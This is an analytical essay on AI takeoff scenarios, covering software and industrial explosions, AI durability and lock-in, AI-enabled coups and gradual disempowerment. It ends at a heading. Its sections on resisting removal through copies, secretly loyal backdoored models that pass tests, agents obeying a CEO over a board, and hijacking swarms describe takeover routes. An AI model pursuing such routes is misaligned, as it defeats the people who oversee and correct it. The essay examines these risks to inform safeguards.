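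Their simplest example has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has found ways to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling will be harder, because the easiest ideas have been used. If it takes three papers, the two AIs will finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they will need three months, so progress is slowing down. With four papers, the second doubling would take as long as the first.

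Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Doubling the software therefore means multiplying the total research by 2^(1/r). But once AI does the research, doubling the software also doubles the pace of research, so:

$$\frac{\text{time for one doubling}}{\text{time for the previous doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

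Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling's time compared with the last | Next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 41, 55 and 74 days |
| 1 | 100% | A month each |
| 1.4 | 82% | 25, 20 and 17 days |
| 3 | 63% | 19, 12 and 7.6 days |

If r stayed at 3, software would improve infinitely within three months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware can run. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Even with r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the recent pace of progress from software and hardware together.

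They estimate r from the history of several kinds of software. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields include 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic puzzle. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they suggest that r is between 1 and 4 for AI.

These figures come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. Researchers use chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to 0.5 to 2. But they think the AIs could still learn a lot from small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of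 its computing power.

Training runs could cause another delay, because they can take months. If the first took two months and each one after that took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains that could otherwise make the AI more capable. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress. That uncertainty is reasonable, because even their final range for r includes values on both sides of 1.

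### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

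The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But suppose the figure was right for the work AI sped up, and the company as a whole was going only twice as fast. Then about 45% of its original research time would have gone to things that AI hadn't sped up at all, perhaps including waiting for experiments to run.

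METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR wasn't confident about this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

METR's results don't show whether r is above 1, because people were still directing the research and Anthropic's computing power was still growing. AI assistants could double the pace of research under those conditions even if progress would later slow down on fixed hardware. Some of the improvement since 2024 also came from reasoning models, which were a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed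 it to these models.

A software explosion would raise an AI's intelligence before its power. If the explosion lasted six months, the company developing the AI would end up with a far more intelligent system but roughly the same chips, buildings and customers. No government would have given the AI any new authority, and no factory would have built anything it designed.

The length of that gap would depend on what the AI tried first. Hacking needs only computers, so it could begin the same day. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could hijack computers across the entire internet if it was more capable than a swarm that attacked unauthorised targets in 2026 and just as badly behaved. New weapons would take longer because somebody would have to make them.

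### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages in which AI could expand the physical economy. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, factories and power stations, doubling the total stock about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

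In the second stage, power could grow even if intelligence stopped increasing. Each new factory could run the same software as the last, just as a new branch of a supermarket doesn't need a cleverer manager. Suppose a country has a tenth of its rival's industrial capacity, but its capacity doubles every year while the rival's grows by 3%. It will catch up in about three and a half years, and a year later it will have almost twice its rival's capacity. It could use the factories to make weapons, even if its robots were no more intelligent than at the start.

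For an industrial explosion to begin, AI would have to be intelligent enough to run every step of production without people, from mining to repairs. A single missing step could hold back all the others. For instance, the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the company ASML makes. Robots that could build everything except those machines could multiply only as fast as ASML supplied the chipmakers, unless they used older chips or learned to build the machines themselves.

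I find an annual doubling time plausible for existing factories but much less certain for a complete economy, because mines and power stations often take many years to open. A determined government could cut the time spent on permits and disputes with neighbours, but digging a mine would still take a while.

The software and industrial explosions could also speed each other up. A more intelligent AI might design robots that take less time to build, and more factories would produce more chips. But either explosion could happen first, and they would benefit different people. A software explosion would give the biggest advantage to whoever had the best AI and the chips to run it. In an industrial explosion, a country with many factories might pull ahead of one with much better AI but few factories.

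### From better models to results

No software or industrial explosion has happened yet, but evidence from 2026 shows how much of AI's progress was reaching the outside world. Some of the obstacles look like delays that would disappear as AI improved or people reorganised their work, but others would remain however intelligent the AI became.

AI's ability at tasks with clear answers was growing very fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon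 trend* and got nearly the same doubling time with every method tried. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

The models did worse when the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained, whereas real jobs involve changing goals and other people.

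Naam thinks METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, are seriously misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds that the longest tasks it can handle there are much shorter than on benchmarks. He also says the gap has been widening. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

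For most kinds of work, AI's lack of good judgement is probably a temporary limit on its power. AI companies can train models on messier tasks, and people have to learn good judgement too. The limit may last much longer in fields such as politics, where feedback is slow.

Software development has a similar gap between effort and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Suppose that releasing software consists of coding, which became 2.8 times faster, and other work that didn't speed up. The formula then implies that the other work took about 64% of the original time. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would rise by only about 56%.

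That calculation is rough, because 180% was the largest increase they found and some of the extra code may have been useless. Most of the other work is testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, and AI can learn to do much of it, so the gap in releases is likely to shrink. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that downloads didn't rise to match the releases, and better AI can't give people more hours in the day to try new apps. AI agents might become the main users of software, though, and then human attention would matter less.

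Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software security flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

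The record also leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept secret, so it mostly measures what AI is doing for defenders. AI can also help attackers turn known flaws into working attacks, so the low share could rise. Defenders will be a more lasting obstacle, because once a computer has installed the fix for a flaw, an attacker needs to find another way in, and the defenders' AI will be looking for it too.

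In biology, AI can now propose designs that work, but they still have to be tested in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general-purpose models, with some help from specialised ones, designed proteins to bind to five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, says that about 11% of the designs did so in laboratory tests. Laboratories can make up for the failures with some extra testing. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works.

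A protein that attaches to its target still needs years of testing before it can become a medicine. Amodei suggests that regulators could accept computer simulations in place of some tests, and that trials could be smaller for drugs with large effects. Both changes would shorten the seven or eight years, but evidence of long-term safety would still take years to collect. An AI could avoid that wait only if it understood the body well enough for people to trust its predictions, and to learn that much it would need data from many past trials.

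AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that intelligence can turn into power quickly. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Businesses and individuals evidently found uses for AI faster than most people had predicted, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow.

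Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, though, and some of them may be paying for results that haven't arrived. In July, revenue was still less than a thousandth of the world economy. If their growth continued, the companies could reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which would still be less than 1% of the world economy. But that would pay for many laboratories and factories, so the companies could run more slow projects at the same time.

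## What makes an AI system hard to end

A factory or drug trial that takes years to complete can add to an AI's power only if the AI is still running at the end. People might delete the AI or change its aims first. An AI is durable if it makes both difficult, which doesn't necessarily require thinking better than people.

### Copies and common causes

Suppose people try to remove an AI that has n copies, and each removal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they remove every copy is:

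$$P(\text{all removed}) = p^n$$

If an AI system has 100 copies and people have a 90% chance of removing any one of them, their chance of removing them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.003%. About ten copies will probably survive, even if none of them is clever.

The formula covers only one attempt to remove the copies. If the survivors can't replace the lost copies, people can try again. The chance that all 100 copies are gone is 37% after two rounds and 99% after four. Redundancy therefore mostly delays their removal, unless something makes new copies as fast as people remove the old ones.

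The formula also assumes that the copies have nothing in common. In practice, one event might remove all of them, such as a power failure or an order from the company that owns them. If the chance of such an event is c, the chance of total removal becomes:

$$P(\text{all removed}) = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

This can never fall below c, no matter how many copies there are. The table uses 90% for p and 5% for c as illustrations, since nobody knows the true values for any real AI.

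| Copies | Chance of removing all, with no common cause | Chance of removing all, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | Under 0.003% | 5.0% |

Beyond about 50 copies, adding more hardly helps. Running some of them in another country, under another owner, would help much more. For a commercial model that only its developer can run, c may be close to 100%, because the developer can withdraw every copy with one decision. That stops being true once the developer publishes the model's parameters.

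### What AI depended on in 2026

In 2026, the most capable models ran on specialised chips in large data centres, so even copies with different owners all depended on cooling, electricity and a supply of new chips. Losing these would stop them at very different speeds. Chips shut down within minutes if their cooling fails. A data centre that loses its electricity supply can often run on diesel generators for a day or two before it needs more fuel. Most of the world's advanced chips come from one company, TSMC, which makes them mainly in Taiwan. If the chip plants closed, though, existing AI systems would keep running for years on the chips they already had.

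Those chips would wear out. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it can't replace a broken chip. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. Pumps and power supplies might fail sooner.

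AI therefore still needed people, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't change that. Until robots could do the work instead, as in the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, people could in principle stop every large model by cutting the power. But they would be very reluctant to, because that would also stop hospitals, banks and everything else that uses the same data centres.

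### GPT-4o's extra six months

A system can also last because people don't want to lose it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2024, is an example of a weaker model that outlasted its planned end. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes and points out that they gave users no notice period.

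Users protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that it returned for all paid users on 12 August. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as saying that GPT-5 "performs better in most ways", but that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

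*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an attachment to it as a companion. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common such reliance or attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

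OpenAI then made GPT-4o easier to give up. It gave GPT-5 a warmer personality within days, and later said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners called this figure misleading, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically.

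This time, OpenAI didn't change its mind, though users again threatened to cancel their subscriptions (Mint, *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*). Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default. It therefore lasted about 190 days past its planned end, including the few days when it was unavailable.

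*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the campaign was continuing and that its main petition had 23,930 signatures in October. It described the movement's victory in August 2025 as its only one. By October, the movement's demands had shrunk. Some supporters wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's parameters, and one coalition asked it at least to promise not to delete them. Publishing the parameters would make GPT-4o far harder to end than any protest could.

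Businesses kept access to the model for longer than the people who protested did. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes, its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and its published schedule for developers, who use the model through a programming interface (API).

| Who was using GPT-4o | When OpenAI withdrew it, or plans to |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | August 2025 |
| Paying ChatGPT users | 13 February 2026 |
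| Businesses and universities with custom versions | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers with software that uses the API | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI says it gives developers notice so they can test a replacement and move their software to it. A company may have to check thousands of automated replies before it can switch, while a person can try another chatbot in a minute. Developers also pay for what they use, which gives OpenAI a reason to wait. It still has a reason to retire old models eventually, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, as Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains.

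Nobody has shown that GPT-4o did anything to organise its own return, though some of its personas had encouraged users to spread them. People kept it because it was useful or they liked it. That required it to be fairly capable, but not as capable as the model that replaced it.

### Software that outlives its programmers

Government software can last for decades in the same way. The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology. Agencies typically report that about 80% of this goes on running existing systems, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress. In 2019, GAO identified the ten critical systems most in need of modernising. FedScoop reports that agencies had modernised only three by 2025, and that the remaining systems, which support services such as health care and tax processing, were between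 23 and 59 years old.

These programs don't reason, and they are hard to replace partly because so much depends on them. A new tax system has to handle every exception that the old one does, including some recorded only in the code, and it has to work on its first day. If it cost $200 million and saved $20 million a year, it would pay for itself in ten years, but the official who has to ask for the money may well have left by then.

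An AI that ran a tax office could become as hard to remove as the old software. It might be even harder to remove if the staff who understood the rules had retired, because nobody could easily check whether a replacement was making the right decisions.

### How an institution could keep its aims fixed

Old software can survive while its owners change what it is for. A system could be durable in a stronger sense if its aims also stayed the same. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They think this would require AI that can do the work people do, but not AI that is more intelligent than people.

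Human institutions change partly because their members die and the people who replace them want different things. A founding document can't prevent this, because later readers disagree about how it applies to situations its writers never imagined. An institution run by AI could instead store a complete digital mind that understood the founders' goals in detail, and run a copy of it to consult whenever a new question came up.

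Computers can preserve such a file extremely accurately by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. With three copies and a vote every year, an error lasts only if at least two copies of the same bit flip in the same year. If q is the chance of a flip, the chance of a lasting error is:

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 \approx 3q^2 = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

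With 15 copies, at least eight would have to flip, and the chance falls to about 6 × 10⁻²¹. A file of a trillion bits would then have less than a 1% chance of even one lasting error in a million years. Real error-correcting codes achieve this reliability with much less storage. But like the calculation for copies of an AI, this one assumes that failures are independent. A single fire could destroy every copy if they were stored together, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

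Preserving the original mind in a file isn't enough to keep the institution's goals stable, because the AI systems that do its daily work would learn from experience, and their goals might drift. The institution could use fresh copies of the stored mind to examine these systems' decisions and replace any system that had changed too much. The overseers wouldn't have time to drift if the institution regularly reset them to the original.

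A newly reset overseer would know nothing about recent events. Somebody would have to brief it, and a worker whose goals had drifted might write a misleading briefing. Several overseers could investigate separately, but copies of one mind might all fall for the same trick.

### What could end a lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a worldwide catastrophe could end even a very stable institution. Distant backups would protect it against smaller disasters, and AI workers could rebuild what it lost. But even tiny risks add up over time. An institution with a one in 100,000 chance of destruction each year would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a million years. To have an even chance, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Spreading to other planets might lower the risk that far, though nobody can estimate such risks reliably.

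Competition is a more immediate problem. An institution with fixed goals could still adopt new technology, but it would presumably spend some of its resources on those goals, while a rival might spend everything on growth. If the institution grew by 2.9% a year and an equally large rival by 3%, the rival would be about 2.6 times its size after 1,000 years. The institution could keep up by postponing spending on its goals, but then it might never pursue them.

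*AGI and Lock-in* answers the objection about competition by starting from a position with no serious rivals. Its claim about millions of years concerns an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and equip to defend itself. Such an institution has enormous power from the beginning, so fixed goals would help it keep that power rather than acquire it.

It also matters how intelligent everyone else is. Overseers with human-level ability could probably supervise workers with the same ability. But if a rival had superintelligent AI, or the institution's own workers became superintelligent, the overseers might not understand what the rival or the workers were doing. So human-level AI is enough only if the institution can stop anyone from building much more intelligent AI.

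The founders might also get the goals wrong. Training doesn't store a model's goals in a form that people can simply read and correct, and a model might have learned goals slightly different from the ones its developers intended. Error correction would then preserve the mistake. The argument still holds, because an institution can maintain a mistaken goal as firmly as the intended one.

A mistake could make the institution unstable if its goals conflicted and its AI systems disagreed about which came first. A commenter on the forum post *The Control Problem* also points out that error correction can't keep a system's behaviour stable, and Ellen made a similar point about digital fingerprints. An unchanged file can behave in new ways when it meets new situations, as an unchanged law can have new effects when technology changes. The overseers are supposed to deal with this by judging what the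 workers do rather than checking their code. Nobody has run an AI system for anything close to a century, so it is unknown whether the overseers could do this dependably for even that long.

A lock-in doesn't have to last millions of years to matter, however. A regime that kept its goals fixed for 200 years would shape the lives of everyone born in that time. The argument is also considerably more convincing on this scale, because the regime could tolerate a much higher risk of destruction and its overseers would face fewer situations that the founders hadn't foreseen.

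### When durability brings power

A model that exists only in storage can last for a very long time, but it has no power because its parameters can't do anything until somebody runs them. Anthropic has promised to keep the parameters of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That includes Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports.

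A system that people depend on can limit what they do, even if it has no goals. In March 2020, US lawmakers wanted to replace the full wages of people who lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many states' unemployment systems were too old to quickly calculate a different amount for each person, so Congress settled on a flat $600 a week.

An AI in the same position could have goals of its own. If it decided who received benefits, and the state couldn't pay anyone without it, officials might have to tolerate some decisions they disliked. It would have power over them without being more intelligent than them. GPT-4o never had this kind of power, because it controlled nothing OpenAI needed, and OpenAI could remove it once the complaints seemed manageable.

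Durability can also help an AI gain power slowly. A million dollars that earns 5% a year becomes about $130 million in a century, so an AI that nobody could remove might become rich just by waiting. But the AI would need either a legal right to own the money or a person to hold it on its behalf.

The power an AI system gains from people's dependence on it also varies with whether they can replace that particular system. A hospital might be unable to work without AI but able to change suppliers in an afternoon. If one supplier's AI behaved badly, the hospital would switch to another. The hospital would be in a far weaker position if every supplier sold copies of the same model.

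## How takeoff and control change when intelligence and power separate

A hospital that can't replace its AI depends on it even if the model is mediocre, while a brilliant model in a sealed laboratory may affect nobody outside. A takeoff could start from either situation, or an AI's intelligence and power could rise together. How it started would affect how much warning people got and who ended up in charge.

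### If intelligence rises first

Suppose a software explosion has just made a company's AI far better than people at research. Outsiders would see new theorems, record test scores and many newly discovered security flaws, but much less change in employment, life expectancy or the number of weapons any army owned. They might miss even the early signs if the company kept its best model to itself for months.

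People would have as long to react as an AI took to turn its intelligence into power, which might be years for medicines and factories but less than a day for hacking.

In the meantime the AI would have little power of its own, but people who already had power could use it to get more. The owner of the computers chooses what the AI works on and can switch it off. An investor can pay a laboratory to make what the AI designs. A minister can sign a decree that it drafted. If the AI found a flaw in the software that most banks use, its owner would decide whether to report the flaw, sell it or use it to rob the banks.

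Control would then depend heavily on who legally controls the company. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the plan for selling shares to the public that Anthropic filed in October 2026 has five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders personally | At most 49.9% on general matters, however many shares exist |
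| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are independent of the company | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so four founders who agree could outvote every other shareholder on anything except the trust's directors. They wouldn't need to own much of the company, since a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep this vote. The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three continuing founders for 90 days.

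Anthropic's trust has a different kind of control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to work through the directors it elects. The trust's power has no end date, but Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the public filing, that a supermajority of the company's investors could terminate the trust.

None of these rules depends on how capable Anthropic's model Claude is. If Claude became a hundred times better at research overnight, the same people would still have the same votes. But votes control a company only while the people inside it carry out the decisions. A board that dismisses a chief executive relies on staff to cancel the passwords. If AI agents did the staff's work and obeyed the chief executive personally, the chief executive could keep control of the company even after the board voted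 for dismissal.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the same problem on the scale of a country in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and both can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had tanks in central Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

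AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar then ask how a few people could get such AI to obey them rather than the law.

A head of state could prepare a coup openly, by replacing human staff with AI systems loyal to one person. The change might look like ordinary modernisation, since armies already give commanders authority over their equipment. Someone at an AI company could prepare one secretly, by training a model that behaves lawfully in tests but would help that person seize power. The army might buy the model, install it in its robots and discover the hidden loyalty only during the coup. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty to them.

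A group could also keep the best AI for itself. The leaders of a project that was far ahead might use its models to plan strategy, design weapons, influence the public and hack their opponents, while everyone else had only older models. They could use these advantages to take over the existing army or build their own. Or they could win office legally and then dismantle the courts and elections that limited them.

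The routes that rely on loyalty could be much faster than building an army, because the victims would pay to replace their own soldiers with robots. A government might spend ten years and hundreds of billions of dollars on military robots, and the plotters would need to control only the software. The plotters wouldn't have to be smarter than anyone else, and the robots might be no smarter than the soldiers they replaced. The group with exclusive access would depend more on superior intelligence, and it would still need time to build any weapons it wanted.

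Secret loyalty is the least certain of these routes because it would have to survive every later round of training and inspection, and one employee who noticed it could ruin the plan. Open loyalty avoids these risks, but citizens could notice the plan and object before the army had replaced many people.

The plotters would also have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized for them, because few humans would be left to check its work. If training had given it slightly different goals from the ones they intended, their coup could become an AI takeover.

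Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable models, and governments to buy military AI from more than one independent supplier. Buying from several suppliers would help only if their models had different origins, because copies of one compromised model would all have the same hidden loyalty.

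### If power rises without greater intelligence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI plotting against them. The paper says that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, so they can't neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

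In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. If AI did the work instead, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to produce coffee.

Several pressures push in this direction, including the competition between companies that Hendrycks describes. Employers must pay a minimum wage and payroll taxes for people but not for AIs. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs and makes AI more necessary.

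The effects spread from one system to another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, which may weaken the rules they face and raise their profits.

People might grow richer even as they direct a shrinking share of the economy's spending. Suppose people direct 95% of spending and AI systems direct the other 5%. If the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 20%, people will direct only about half of all spending after 18 years and 13% after 30, though by then they will be spending 81% more than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic needs, perhaps because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy.

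Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people at nearly everything. But most of their argument would work even if AI never thought better than people, because employers consider price as well as quality. An employer may replace a clerk with an AI that makes twice as many mistakes if it costs a hundredth as much.

An observer would see a growing economy and officials who almost never overrule the software. People might have years or decades to react, but there would be no particular day when they had to. They would gradually lose control, and nobody in particular would gain it. The owners of AI companies might have control for a while, but competition would push them to delegate too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that because no single system or event causes this kind of loss, much of the protection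 has to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. Evolvable AI could also take power from people without anyone being in charge, but in that case the early signs would be unaccounted-for use of computing power and programs that nobody could delete.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says these gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In a real society, Jedlička argues, job losses would also produce strikes, new parties and perhaps violence, and some countries would adopt AI much more slowly than others. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

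If people expect AI to take control, they might cause a crisis before any AI is able to do so, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can ruin a healthy bank because its customers all withdraw their money. Jedlička calls a crisis caused by such expectations a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruption may come from it as well as from advanced AI itself.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that people would have to resist in several places at once, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and media that might restrain them. They show why resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail, and Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed. A country that banned AI from its offices might buy more from countries that hadn't. A backlash can also favour AI, as when ChatGPT's users campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

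Oil gives a rough test of the claim about taxes, since a government with enough oil doesn't need its citizens' labour. Several of the richest oil states are absolute monarchies, as Kulveit and colleagues might predict. But Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, has stayed democratic. This suggests people could keep political power after losing economic importance if they secured it in advance. Even in an oil state, however, the police and the army are people, and a government that replaced them with AI as well would depend less on its citizens than any monarchy has.

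### Overtaking people one kind of work at a time

AI is unlikely to overtake people at everything at once. In any one kind of work, people do better than AI at first. Later, people using AI may do better than people or AI alone. Eventually the people may contribute nothing, or even get in the way. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and can consult a computer, is close to this last stage. Games at the top level nearly always end in draws, and a faster computer could probably make up for whatever the human adds.

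One way to track these changes is to measure how budgets are split between people and AI. If a sensible manager with $1,000 for a project would have spent it all on people in 2020, half on people in 2026 and almost none in 2030, then AI has taken over that kind of work, whatever its test scores. This measure also includes the price of AI, which matters more for gradual disempowerment than how intelligent the AI is.

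The order in which AI takes over different kinds of work could matter as much as the speed. If AI first became very good at negotiating agreements and checking compliance, governments might be able to manage what came next. If it took over AI research first, new models might arrive every few weeks while treaties still took years. People could also lose control while they were still better than AI at many things, because being better at philosophy, for example, would do little to protect a country whose courts, news and payments ran on AI.

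### Instrumental succession

Many arguments about AI takeover rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any final goal would try to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) points out that today's language models don't have a fixed final goal, but serve the goals of millions of users, each for a few minutes at a time. Their developers, however, already do most of what the theory predicts the models would do. They guard the models against theft, improve them and raise enormous sums for chips and electricity.

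Estep argues that this work will gradually pass to the AI. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and the engineers mostly gave directions and reviewed the results. If people can no longer review what the AI does, the AI will be managing its own protection and improvement. Estep compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which the automatic system learns from the driver until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

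The argument about developers is convincing, and it explains how an AI could gain resources and durability without wanting either. The claim that power passes to the AI is less well supported. Farmers have protected wheat, improved it and given it much of the world's best land, but wheat makes no decisions. Unlike wheat, an AI does some of the work itself, but an AI that writes 80% of the code doesn't necessarily make 80% of the decisions. An AI that set the research budget or decided who could switch it off would be better evidence of succession.

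Estep infers that policies concerned only with how AI systems behave will miss the early stages, so governments should also watch the companies and states that control those systems. That follows from the argument. Estep's suggestion that rival AI systems should merge into one global system, to end their competition, is much riskier, because anyone who disliked what the merged system did would have no other supplier.

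### If both rise together

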